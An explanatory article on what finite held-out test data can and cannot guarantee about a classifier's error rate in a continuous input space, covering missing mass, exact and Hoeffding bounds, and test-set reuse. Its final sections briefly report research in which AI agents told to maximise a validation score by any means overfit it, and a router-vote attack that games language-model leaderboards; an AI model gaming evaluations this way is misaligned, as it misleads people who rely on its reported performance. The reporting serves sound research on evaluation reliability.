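# Why finite data cannot guarantee a learned classifier's error rate everywhere in a continuous input space, and what it can guarantee

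## What would a guaranteed bound on a classifier's errors say?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A training procedure produces a learned classifier from a finite list of examples with known correct labels, and the classifier can then label new inputs. The set of all inputs a classifier may receive is its input space, and for many classifiers this space is continuous. If the input is a blood pressure, for example, there are infinitely many possible values between any two, while the examples available for training and testing number in the thousands or millions. In statistical learning theory, mathematicians study what they can establish from such a finite sample about errors on inputs outside it.

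An error bound is an upper limit on how often a classifier is wrong, and it is guaranteed when someone can prove it from stated assumptions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on such proofs. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* lists guarantees on "machine learning model generalisation" among the topics, where generalisation means performance on inputs outside the training data. The term "guaranteed bound" covers several different claims, some of which are easy to establish and others impossible with any amount of resources.

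### A square with 10,000 tested points

In the running example, every input is a point in the unit square, and its correct label is either red or blue. Inputs arrive uniformly, so a region's mass, meaning the chance that a new input falls in it, equals its area. After a classifier has been trained and frozen, a tester runs it on a held-out set of 10,000 fresh labelled points that played no part in training or choosing it. The classifier labels all of them correctly.

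The data distribution is the probability law from which inputs and their correct labels come. It determines where the inputs fall and how likely each label is at a given input. The example stipulates where the inputs fall, but a tester in practice would know neither. The tester does assume that the 10,000 points are independent draws, meaning that all come from this one distribution and no point influences another. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his framework. He gives the example of rain forecasting, where observations from well-separated days are reasonably close to independent. If the tester drew 100 points from the square and then gathered 99 near-copies of each, the points would not be independent, and 10,000 correct answers would provide little more evidence than 100.

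The points must be fresh because a predictor can fit its training points perfectly and still do badly on new inputs. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives an example very close to this one. Inputs fall uniformly in a square of area 2, and the correct label is 1 inside an inner square of area 1 and 0 outside it. The predictor stores the training points and their labels, then returns the stored label for any exact training point and 0 for every other input. It makes no training errors, whatever the sample, but is wrong on half of all new inputs.

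The stored points don't change this predictor's error rate because they have no area. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines an atom as an exact value with positive probability, and calls a distribution nonatomic if it has no atoms. The uniform distribution on the square is nonatomic, so each tested point has probability zero, as do all 10,000 together. With probability one, then, the next input is a point that the tester never checked.

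### Average, regional and pointwise error

Suppose the classifier gives the wrong label throughout one square patch with sides of 0.01 and the right label everywhere else, and the tester doesn't know about the patch.

The average error, or risk, of the classifier c is P(c(X) ≠ Y), the probability that its output for a new input X differs from the correct label Y. Here the risk is the area of the patch, 0.0001, or one input in 10,000. Langford distinguishes this quantity, which nobody can observe, from the empirical error, which is the number of mistakes on a sample. The tester observed zero mistakes, which is consistent with this risk because 10,000 independent points all miss the patch with probability 0.9999^10,000, about 37%.

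Regional error is the same probability given that the input falls in some region A: P(c(X) ≠ Y | X in A). If the patch lies in the bottom-left quarter of the square, the regional error of that quarter is 0.0001/0.25, or 0.0004. The regional error of the patch itself is 1. Pointwise error is the probability of error given one exact input x: P(c(X) ≠ Y | X = x). It is 1 at each point of the patch and 0 elsewhere. Because single points have no mass, definitions of a pointwise guarantee usually allow exceptions on a set of mass zero. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) defines it this way.

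Pointwise error can also lie between 0 and 1, because the input does not always determine the label. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example, two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different. The best possible classifier chooses the more likely label at each input, and its average error is the Bayes error. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) describes it as a measure of the inherent uncertainty in the labels. If labels were red 70% of the time at every point in a strip covering a tenth of the square, the best classifier would call the whole strip red and be wrong on 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of all inputs. More data would not reduce that error. Ten thousand correct answers in a row practically rule out such a strip, so in the running example position alone determines the label.

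### Five claims, from the strongest to the weakest

With the clean test record in hand, somebody might want to make any of these claims about the classifier:

1. No error anywhere in a region. If the region is the whole square, the label is right at every one of infinitely many points.
2. Bounded error at every input. At each exact point, the probability of a wrong label is at most, say, 1%.
3. Bounded error in every region of some size. Take any region with a mass of at least 0.1, whatever its shape: at most 1% of the inputs that fall there get a wrong label.
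4. Bounded average error for a classifier already trained. Over the square as a whole, at most 1% of inputs get a wrong label.
5. No bound, only a ranking of inputs by trustworthiness. The answer at one point deserves more trust than the answer at another, with no error rate attached to either.

When the no-error claim covers the whole square, it implies the three bounds beneath it. It is also stronger than any statement of probability, because a classifier that is wrong at only one exact point has an average error of zero but still makes the claim false. A bound at every input also holds for every region, because a region's error is an average of the errors at its points. A bound on every large region limits the average error, because the whole square is a region with mass 1. The ranking does not follow from an average bound, and it comes last because nobody can calculate an error rate from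 it.

In the running example, bounding the pointwise error is nearly the same as requiring no errors. An input's position determines its label, so a fixed classifier's pointwise error is either 0 or 1. A bound of 1% at every input therefore means no errors, except on a set of probability zero.

The difference between an average bound and a pointwise bound is much greater, and Barber and colleagues explain it with a medical example. They study prediction intervals, where an error means that the true value falls outside the interval. Suppose a doctor tells each patient what range of blood pressure reduction to expect from a drug, such as 10 to 15 mmHg, and these ranges are right for 95% of patients on average. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right for more than 95% of older patients. The flawed patch in the square is a smaller example of the same problem.

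A bound on the average error also limits the error within a region, but the limit is weaker for smaller regions. The errors inside a region cannot outnumber the errors overall, so if the average error is at most ε, the error in a region of mass at least δ is at most ε/δ. Barber and colleagues prove the version for intervals in a few lines. If the average error is at most 0.1%, the error is at most 1% in any region that covers a tenth of the square, and at most 10% in any region that covers a hundredth. For a region that covers a thousandth, the limit is 100%, so the bound gives no information about that region or about the patch, which is a tenth that size.

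A tester who cares about only one region has an easier task. If she picks the bottom-left quarter before the test, about 2,500 of the held-out points will fall in it, and she can use them as a separate held-out set for that region. A claim about every region at once is harder to guarantee because it also covers regions that someone draws tightly around the flaw after the test.

A classifier can rank people well even if a user can't read its scores as probabilities. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) uses the example of a classifier that gives each of 10,000 people a probability of having a disease. The classifier is calibrated if 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the disease, and likewise for every other score. Squaring all the scores would leave the ranking unchanged, but the classifier would no longer be calibrated, because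 the group in which 30% have the disease would now have a score of 9%.

### What the probability is over, and what the proof assumes

"With 95% confidence, the average error is at most b" contains two probabilities. The average error is the probability of a mistake over the draw of the next input and its label. The 95% is the confidence level, a probability over the draw of the test data. Langford's standard wording is "With probability 1−δ over an i.i.d. draw of some sample", the error rate is below a figure computed from δ and the observed mistakes (i.i.d. stands for independent and identically distributed). If the tester repeated the test many times, each time with 10,000 new points, and computed b by the same recipe, the classifier and its true average error would stay the same while b varied, and b would be a correct upper limit in at least 95% of the tests. The tester cannot know whether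 this particular test gave a b that is too low. For a test with no mistakes on 10,000 points, Langford's formula gives b as about 0.03%.

Other guarantees combine the two probabilities into one. The doctor's 95% is taken over the training data, the next patient and that patient's outcome together. Such a guarantee is an average over the data sets that might have been drawn, so, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, nearly all later predictions could still fail after an unusual batch of data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), for example, sets a threshold using a control sample of 5,000 scores. Averaged over possible control samples, the threshold's false-positive rate is about 0.1%. For the sample actually drawn, the paper can certify a rate of 0.18% at 95% confidence.

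Statisticians use the word "conditional" for two different kinds of guarantee. One holds the data fixed and applies to the particular classifier learned from them. The other, a pointwise guarantee, holds the next input fixed and is far harder to prove.

Guarantees also differ in their assumptions. A distribution-free bound is valid for every data distribution. The 0.03% figure does not rely on the inputs being uniform, and it would still hold if they were concentrated in one corner of the square, or if red and blue alternated on a chequerboard too fine for the test points to reveal. It does require the test points to be drawn independently from the distribution on which the classifier will be used.

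*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) explicitly limits its guarantee to exchangeable data, meaning that shuffling the order of the calibration points and the new point leaves their joint probability unchanged. This condition is slightly weaker than requiring independent draws. A new point from a class with no labelled examples breaks it, so the guarantee does not cover that point. Similarly, the 0.03% would not apply to green points that began to appear in the square after the test.

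Guarantees also differ in the sample sizes they cover. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026), which covers tests for a change in a sequence of data, separates guarantees that hold at the sample size actually used from those that hold only in the limit as the sample grows. A limit result on its own does not give a numerical bound for a sample of 10,000 points.

### Promises made before any data are seen

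All five claims concern a classifier that already exists. A guarantee can instead concern the training procedure, and we can state it before collecting any examples. The best-known guarantees of this kind come from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The procedure chooses from a hypothesis class, a set of candidate classifiers fixed in advance, such as all those that label the inside of some upright rectangle red and the rest of the square blue. The class is PAC learnable if, for every error level ε and failure probability δ, there is a number m such that m independent examples are enough for the procedure to return, with probability at least 1−δ, a classifier whose average error is at most ε. The same m must work for every distribution of inputs and for every labelling rule that some member of the class reproduces without error.

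That last condition is strong, and an analyst can seldom check it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David therefore also define an agnostic version, which drops the condition but guarantees only that the error will be at most ε above that of the best classifier in the class. If the best rectangle is wrong on 20% of the square, a guarantee with ε = 1% allows an error of up to 21%.

A bound computed after testing a frozen classifier depends on the observed mistakes and needs no theory of how the classifier was produced, so it applies to a neural network or a hand-written rule. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, warn against treating a result about one fitted model as a result about the algorithm that produced it. For example, researchers write that logistic regression performs well on a problem and support this with a held-out test of one fitted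 model. Their claim is about the algorithm's expected error over all the training sets it might have received, but the test evaluates only that model, and a different training set could have led to a worse one.

Luo and Barber prove that the two questions also differ in difficulty. An analyst who can only run the algorithm and look at its output can infer little about the algorithm's expected error at a given training-set size unless the available data set is many times larger. A reasonably large held-out set is enough to estimate the error of one fitted model.

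How hard an error bound is to obtain depends on what it claims. Bounding a trained classifier's average error takes only fresh labelled data and a simple calculation. Forsyth's *A Little Learning Theory* calls held-out error a very good predictor of test error, but dismisses bounds computed from training error as far too loose to matter in practice. When inputs are continuous, only trivial methods can satisfy a distribution-free bound at every input, as *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) recounts. Without further assumptions, Langford's framework cannot establish before training whether learning will work on a problem at all.

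## Can finitely many correct answers show that a classifier is right throughout a region?

Finitely many correct answers can show that a classifier is right throughout a region if the tester has checked every input there or already knows enough about how the correct labels vary. A continuous region contains infinitely many inputs, so she can never check them all. Without that knowledge of the labels, no finite number of correct answers rules out an error between the tested points.

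The frozen classifier from the running example could be operating in either of two worlds, both with inputs distributed uniformly over the square. In the clean world, it labels every point correctly. In the flawed world, the correct labels are the same except inside the faulty patch described earlier, where red and blue are swapped. The patch can now have any small probability mass p. The tester can detect the difference only if a test point lands in the patch. One point misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent points all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. When they do, her record of points and labels is the same in both worlds.

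For 10,000 test points, the chance of a miss depends on the pocket's size as follows:

| Mass of the pocket | Test points expected inside it | Chance that all 10,000 miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.0003 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 99% |

More testing raises the chance of finding any particular pocket. A million points would almost certainly find one of mass 0.0001, but they would miss a pocket of mass 0.000001 with probability 37%, and one a hundred times smaller with probability 99%. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the same formula as an upper limit: a rule with an error above ε passes m independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Passing every test is therefore good evidence against large pockets but almost no evidence against very small ones.

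The pocket can be split into many pieces. Suppose we cut the area of 0.0001 into 10,000 squares with sides of 0.0001 and place them on a regular grid, 0.01 apart. The tester still misses all of them 37% of the time, but every point of the unit square lies within about 0.007 of a wrong label. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) studies learners that must be right throughout a small ball around a typical input. It proves that without assumptions about the distribution, a sample of polynomial size is not enough for any non-trivial class of labelling rules, even with unlimited computing power. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) defines a trivial class as one with at most two rules, which differ at every input, so a single example settles which is true. In other classes, two rules can very probably give the same labels on the whole sample and yet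 disagree somewhere close to each of a fixed share of all inputs. The argument also applies to real-valued inputs.

### Why a cleverer analysis does not help

Suppose a judge must decide from the tester's record whether it came from the clean world or the flawed one. If the tests miss the pocket, the record is the same in both worlds. If she then names the clean world with probability a, she is wrong with probability 1 − a in the clean world and a in the flawed one, and at least one of these is 50% or more. The tests miss a pocket of mass 0.0001 37% of the time, so in one of the two worlds she errs at least half that often, or about 18% of the time.

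*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for learners, which must find the correct labelling rule from examples. Let p be the smallest mass on which two candidate rules disagree. For any learner given fewer than 1/(2p) examples, there is a candidate rule that it has at least a 1/4 chance of failing to identify. For p = 0.0001, the threshold is 5,000 examples. The no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns learning algorithms faced with every possible labelling, also depends on rules that agree on the sample and differ outside it.

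A finite sample can also miss details of the input distribution. *Learning Low-Density Separators* (2008) constructs two probability densities on the interval from 0 to 1 that are equal outside a small set. When the sample misses that set, no algorithm can do better than a coin flip at identifying which density produced the sample. A tester who had to check from her 10,000 points that inputs are uniform would face the same difficulty.

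The judge had to choose between only two worlds, but a certificate that the classifier is right throughout the square must rule out pockets of every size, which is harder. Suppose a procedure either issues the certificate or does not, based on the record, and we require it to issue a false one at most 5% of the time in any world. When the test points miss the pocket, the procedure behaves identically in the clean and flawed worlds. It can certify at most 5% of the time in the flawed world, and the test points hit the pocket with probability at most np, so it can certify with probability at most 5% + np in the clean world. For a pocket of one millionth and 10,000 points, this bound is 6%. But the requirement covers all pockets, however small, so np can be as close to zero as we like, and the procedure can issue a true certificate in the clean world at most 5% of the time.

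A procedure that ignores the data and issues a certificate at random one time in twenty performs just as well. Angelopoulos and colleagues take the same limit in a proof about prediction sets, where they mix an arbitrarily rare spike into a distribution. They illustrate it with one data set and two possible curves, one smooth and one with a tall spike between the observed points.

### Missing mass

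Like the memorising predictor's stored examples, the tester's 10,000 points have a total probability of zero. Statisticians call the probability of everything outside the sample the missing mass. In *The Missing Mass Problem*, Berend and Kontorovich (2011) give fish in a pond and words in a language corpus as typical applications, and note that Alan Turing worked on estimating such frequencies while breaking the Enigma cipher. In biology, the missing mass is usually the probability of finding an unseen genetic variant in new samples, which researchers need to decide how many more genomes to sequence, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

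The usual estimate of the missing mass, the chance that the next item is new, is the share of items in the sample that appear exactly once. It is named after Turing and his colleague Irving J. Good. If 600 words occur only once in a text of 10,000 words, the estimated chance that the next word is new is 6%. This works because a word removed at random and treated as the next observation is new to the remaining text exactly when it occurred once in the full text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) includes a proof that the expected values of this estimate and of the missing mass are very close for any distribution. In the square, all 10,000 points are distinct, so the estimate is 100%. The true value is also 100%, and would remain so after a billion points.

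When the missing mass is small, a tester may want an estimate with low relative error, for example to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator achieves this for every distribution, even as the sample grows. So even when inputs repeat, estimating the missing mass this precisely requires assumptions about the distribution.

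A missing mass of 100% may overstate the tester's ignorance, since a new input can lie very close to one she has checked. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) studies the chance that a new observation falls farther than a chosen distance from all earlier ones. In ordinary spaces such as the square, this chance goes to zero as the sample grows. With 10,000 points drawn uniformly from the square, a new input away from the edges has about a 4% chance of being more than 0.01 from every tested point. The other 96% of such inputs have a tested neighbour within that distance, but the neighbour's label is informative only if labels rarely change over such distances. The tested labels alone do not establish this, so it requires an assumption such as smoothness or separation.

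### What uncountability contributes

The same problem arises on a computer, which stores coordinates with finite precision, so there are finitely many possible inputs instead of uncountably many. If each coordinate of the square has 32 bits, there are 2^64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and the tester has checked at most 10,000 of them. The missing mass is no longer exactly 1, but it is less than one trillionth below 1.

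A finite input space makes a difference when the sample can cover all of it. Suppose there are only 1,000 possible inputs, all equally likely. The chance that 10,000 random draws miss a given input is about 0.005%, so the chance that they miss at least one is below 5%. If the tester has seen all 1,000 inputs, the classifier labeled them all correctly, and each input has only one correct label, her results prove that the classifier makes no errors. With a million equally likely inputs, the same number of draws would leave about 99% untested, and the two-worlds argument would apply almost unchanged.

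In a finite domain, the expected missing mass also has a limit that holds for every distribution. After n draws, an input with probability q contributes q(1 − q)^n to the expected missing mass, which is at most 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. For M possible inputs the total is therefore at most M/(en), or 3.7% for 1,000 inputs and 10,000 draws. A countably infinite domain has no such limit, because the distribution can spread over enough inputs to leave nearly all of the mass unseen.

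Even in a finite domain, being right everywhere can take far more examples than being right on average. György and colleagues illustrate this with inputs made up of yes-or-no features. One rule labels every input 0. Another labels the all-zero input 1 and every other input 0. When all inputs are equally likely, telling these rules apart reliably takes a number of examples comparable to the size of the whole domain. For 100 features, that is about 10^30 examples, whereas getting the average error below 1% takes on the order of 100², or 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

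Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, show when a discrete distribution behaves like a continuous one in a related problem, putting a confidence interval around the average outcome at a new input. This depends on the distribution's effective support size, roughly the number of distinct inputs needed to capture most of its mass. If this size is far above n², where n is the sample size, the sample will very probably contain no repeated input, and the intervals cannot shrink towards zero width, as with a nonatomic distribution. If it is well below n², the intervals can shrink as data accumulate, even if most inputs never appear in the sample. For example, a sample of 10,000 gives an n² of 100 million. If there are only a million equally likely inputs, the sample will contain about 50 matching pairs, and the differences between outcomes within a pair help an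 analyst separate noise from errors in the fitted function. The guarantee is still an average over the next input, so it doesn't certify any particular unseen input.

Under a nonatomic distribution, the missing mass stays at 1 however long testing continues, and inputs never repeat. In a countable domain it falls to zero, because every input with positive probability turns up eventually. Even then, a guarantee for an input that has not turned up yet can be empty. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method that gives valid prediction sets at each of finitely many inputs, but for an input absent from the calibration data, it returns the set of all possible outcomes.

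The impossibility itself needs only two ingredients, some mass that the sample has not reached and no constraint on the labels there.

### No errors, or errors with no mass

One distinction that does depend on uncountability is between "no error at any point" and "errors only on a set of mass zero", and random data cannot reveal it. For example, the rules "red if the first coordinate is at least as large as the second" and "red if the first coordinate is strictly larger" disagree only on the diagonal of the square, which has no area. A classifier that follows one rule when the other is correct is wrong at infinitely many points, but its average error is exactly zero. With probability one, even an endless sequence of random tests would never hit the diagonal.

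Finite data also cannot certify the weaker claim that the classifier errs only on a set of mass zero, though this claim may be enough for a tester who draws inputs from the same distribution, since she would never meet those errors. The certificate argument still applies because the pocket in the flawed world has positive mass. For a pocket of fixed mass p, the probability (1 − p)^n that n tests all miss it falls to zero as n grows. But the tester must stop at some n, and that many tests would probably miss a small enough pocket. A single observed error, however, does refute the weaker claim (with probability one).

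Errors on a set of inputs with probability zero can also become relevant if the input distribution changes. György and colleagues observe that, for a fixed labelling rule, a classifier's highest error on any single input equals its highest average error under any input distribution. If a user began to submit only pairs of equal numbers, the classifier with the wrong rule for ties would always be wrong.

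### The reply that real labels are not arbitrary

A natural objection is that the flawed world is contrived. Labels in real problems follow patterns, so we would not expect a tiny patch of blue inside a red area for no reason.

This is often a sensible belief, but it is an assumption about the world that does not follow from the 10,000 correct answers. If the test points all miss the pocket, those answers are equally likely whether or not the pocket exists. The tester also could not establish regularity by spending her budget on 5,000 pairs of neighbouring points to check whether neighbours have the same label. A pair can reveal the pocket only if at least one of its points falls inside, and the probability of that is at most about 2p. For p = 0.0001, the probability that all 5,000 pairs miss is at least about 37%, which is no better than with 10,000 separate points.

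The problem also remains when the candidate rules are simple. György and colleagues use the two rules about ties in a computer version, where each input is a pair of 50-bit numbers. Both rules are linear, meaning that each compares a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold, and both divide the inputs almost equally between the labels. They disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which under uniform sampling has probability 2^−50, or about one in a million billion. A learner therefore needs on the order of 2^50 examples to tell them apart reliably. A learner that ignored the data and always returned the "at least as large" rule would be right everywhere if that happened to be the true rule, but its correctness wouldn't depend on the examples.

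An assumption must rule out small pockets of error. Suppose the tester knew that the classifier was either free of error or wrong on at least a thousandth of the inputs. Her clean record would then be strong evidence that it was free of error, except possibly on a set of probability zero, because a classifier wrong on a thousandth of the inputs would have only a 0.005% chance of producing that record. Under stronger assumptions, far fewer examples can be enough. György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule on d yes-or-no features, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which a standard learner, the maximum-margin classifier, recovers the rule at every input. With 100 features, at most 202 examples are enough to determine the labels of about 10^30 inputs. But the true rule has to be linear, and the examples have to be chosen by a teacher who already knows it.

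György and colleagues also distinguish tasks by what defines the correct answer. They consider it clearly impossible, in general, to succeed on new data of any origin when only data define the correct answer, as in image or speech recognition. In deductive reasoning or arithmetic, explicit rules fix the correct answer for every well-formed input. A programmer can therefore examine the logic of a procedure for comparing two 50-bit numbers and prove, without sampling a tie, that it handles ties correctly.

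## What does a held-out test set guarantee?

A held-out test set guarantees an upper limit on a trained classifier's average error. The tester's 10,000 correct answers cannot rule out a small region where the classifier is wrong, but they limit the total probability mass of all such regions.

To turn this into an exact limit, the tester counts errors. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) shows that the number of errors a fixed classifier makes on n independent test points follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin whose chance of heads is the classifier's average error, θ. The probability of each count depends only on n and θ, so the resulting limit is distribution-free.

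### The exact limit and the rule of three

In 1934 Clopper and Pearson used the binomial distribution to construct limits for an unknown proportion. If the tester observes k errors, she calculates, for each possible average error θ, how likely a classifier with that average error would be to make k errors or fewer. She discards θ if this probability is below 5%, and the largest value left is her upper limit at 95% confidence. The limit is too low only if she discards the true average error, which happens in fewer than 5% of tests. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) applies the same one-sided limit to the errors of prediction sets.

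If the classifier makes no errors on n test points, the limit is the θ that solves (1 − θ)^n = 0.05. For n = 10,000, θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000), or about 0.03%, as mentioned earlier. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has an adverse reaction, the reaction rate is below 3/1,500, or one in 500, at 95% confidence. A tester needs about 300 correct answers in a row to show an average error below 1%, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1%.

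If the classifier had made 20 errors in 10,000, an observed rate of 0.2%, the limit would be 0.29%, because a classifier with that average error would have a 5% chance of making 20 or fewer errors. For k errors in n examples, software usually computes the limit as a quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives this formula for two-sided intervals, which split the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. With 20 errors, the two-sided interval runs from 0.12% to 0.31%.

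The same work contrasts this exact method with Gaussian approximations, which can fail badly when errors are rare. The simplest approximation estimates the spread of the error count from the observed error rate. If the tester sees no errors, the estimated spread and the upper limit on the true error rate are both zero, but finite data cannot guarantee a zero error rate.

The exact limit is conservative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as guaranteed to contain the true value at least as often as claimed, but often wider than necessary. For example, a classifier whose only flaw is the patch of mass 0.01% has an average error below 0.03%. No test on 10,000 points can produce a limit lower than 0.03%, so for this classifier the limit is correct every time, not just 95% of the time. *On the Estimation of Confidence Intervals for Binomial Population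 Proportions in Astronomy* (2010) calculated that, for samples of up to 100, these intervals contain the true value far more often than their stated confidence of 68.3%.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the first error bounds

Wassily Hoeffding published a simpler but looser bound in 1963. For a fixed classifier and n fresh test points, the probability that the observed error rate differs from the average error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). A tester who wants only an upper limit can drop the factor of 2 and add ε to the observed rate. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to 5% gives ε = √(ln 20 / (2n)), which is about 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 test points.

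| Errors in 10,000 | Observed rate | Exact upper limit | Hoeffding upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.29% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10.5% | 11.2% |
| 5,000 | 50% | 50.8% | 51.2% |

Hoeffding's margin is the same in every row because it allows for the most variable case, an error rate of 50%. When the classifier makes no test errors, Hoeffding's limit is about 40 times the exact one. The margin also shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the tester would need about 17 million correct answers and no errors to bring the limit down to 0.03%. Theorists still use the inequality because it covers any score between 0 and 1, not only right and wrong answers, and its short formula is easy to extend to many classifiers at once. For a single classifier's error count, the exact limit is better, and Langford argues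 that researchers should make it their standard way of reporting results.

Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, state Hoeffding's bound for fresh test points and call it reasonably tight. But they write that a statistician rarely has spare labelled examples and would add any she had to the training data. They therefore looked for distribution-free bounds that use only the training examples.

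*A Distribution-Free Performance Bound in Error Estimation* (Devroye and Wagner, 1976) covers linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. It limits the gap between such a classifier's error on its own training examples and its true error, however the line was chosen. The proof relies on a theorem by Vapnik and Chervonenkis that covers all possible lines at once, which makes the margin much wider than it would be for fresh test points. For a line across the square and 10,000 training points of one colour, the formula gives a margin of about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with Hoeffding's two-sided margin of 1.4 for 10,000 fresh points.

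The 1979 paper covers rules that label a new input from its nearest training examples. Training error is useless for the simplest of these rules, because each training point is its own nearest neighbour. The deleted estimate avoids this problem by hiding each example in turn and predicting its label from the others. Devroye and Wagner proved that the chance of a large gap between this estimate and the rule's true error falls exponentially as the sample grows, but the constants in their bound are poor. For the nearest-neighbour rule in the square with 10,000 examples, the bound limits the gap to about 75 percentage points at 95% confidence, while an earlier bound by Rogers and Wagner limits it to about 11. The exponential bound is tighter only for much larger samples and confidence levels far above 95%.

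### Conditions on the test

The test points must be drawn independently from the distribution the classifier will face in use, and even careful data collection may not achieve this. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) recount in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that accuracy dropped by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11–14% on the new ImageNet images, mostly because the new images came from a slightly different distribution.

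The labels in the test set must also be correct, because the tester counts disagreements between the classifier and the recorded labels. Suppose one recorded label in 200 is wrong. The classifier may make the same mistakes as the people who labelled the data, and the count would miss those errors. Finding no disagreements on 10,000 points would still limit the disagreement rate to 0.03%, but the limit on the average error would rise to 0.03% + 0.5%, or 0.53%.

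Finally, the classifier must be fixed before anyone sees its test results. The binomial distribution describes the number of test errors when the classifier was chosen independently of the test points. If a developer uses the test scores to choose or improve the classifier, its errors on those points no longer behave like independent coin tosses.

### Using the same test set many times

Suppose a developer submits 1,000 classifiers that each colour the square at random in a very fine speckle. All of them have a true accuracy of 50%, but by luck the best will score about 51.6% on the 10,000 test points. The tester can allow for this if she has the full list of classifiers before the test. She divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by 1,000 and applies Hoeffding's bound to each classifier, which raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.2 points. For a classifier that makes no errors on the test,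 the same division raises the exact limit on its error rate from 0.03% to 0.1%.

A developer who sees all the scores can get a much higher test score by combining the classifiers than by choosing the best one. He keeps every classifier that scored above 50%, swaps the colours predicted by every one that scored below, and has all 1,000 vote on each point. The vote gets about 60% of the test points right, and would get about 79% with 10,000 submissions, but it gets only half of all new points right. The margin of 2.2 points covers only the classifiers on the list, and not the vote, which the developer built using the test scores.

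*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) describes how large a test set must be in the worst case. To evaluate k classifiers from a fixed list to a given accuracy, the tester needs a number of points proportional to log k. If each classifier can depend on earlier scores and the tester must report an accurate score for every one, the number needed is proportional to √k, even with the best possible method of producing the scores. Going from a thousand classifiers to a million doubles log k but multiplies √k by about 32.

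Ordinary reuse seems to do far less damage than this. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of using the test set to choose hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a developer fixes before training. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations and compared the test accuracy of the one that did best on the test set with that of the one that did best on a separate validation set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a smaller data set for recognising paraphrases. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods chose the same combination. The ranking of eight model designs was the same with both methods on CIFAR-10, and on MRPC only two neighbouring designs, too close to tell apart, changed places.

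Fregonara and colleagues point out that random search exploits a test set only weakly, and that they measured single searches instead of years of reuse by many research groups. How much the inflation matters also depends on the error rate being claimed. An extra 0.1 percentage points hardly matters for models that mislabel 5 to 8% of images, but it is more than three times the 0.03% error rate that a tester might want to certify.

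Deliberately exploiting a reused test set produces larger gaps. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks with a majority vote of random "routers", each of which sends every prompt to one of two language models. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the reused test data but not on held-out data in 49% of trials on average. When it showed the task-by-task results of every entry that no earlier entry dominated, the figure rose to 95%. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this weakness affects normal development.

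### Limiting what the test reveals

The most direct remedy is to tune on a validation set and keep a separate test set for one final measurement. If fresh data are too scarce for that, the tester can limit what each test reveals. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied AI agents that develop models and learn only whether each submission beats the best one so far. Suppose an agent makes 50 submissions and the seventh improvement ends the search. The test data have told the agent only which submissions were improvements. The first submission always counts as one, so there are about 14 million patterns for the other six. Each pattern leads to one model, so in principle someone could have listed all 14 million models before the test and applied the same correction as for any other fixed list.

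The correction remains practical because the margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length. With 5,000 test points, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. In experiments on data sets that included images, text and census records, agents with this one-bit feedback found models at least as good as those found by agents that saw full scores. But when Bertran and colleagues gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

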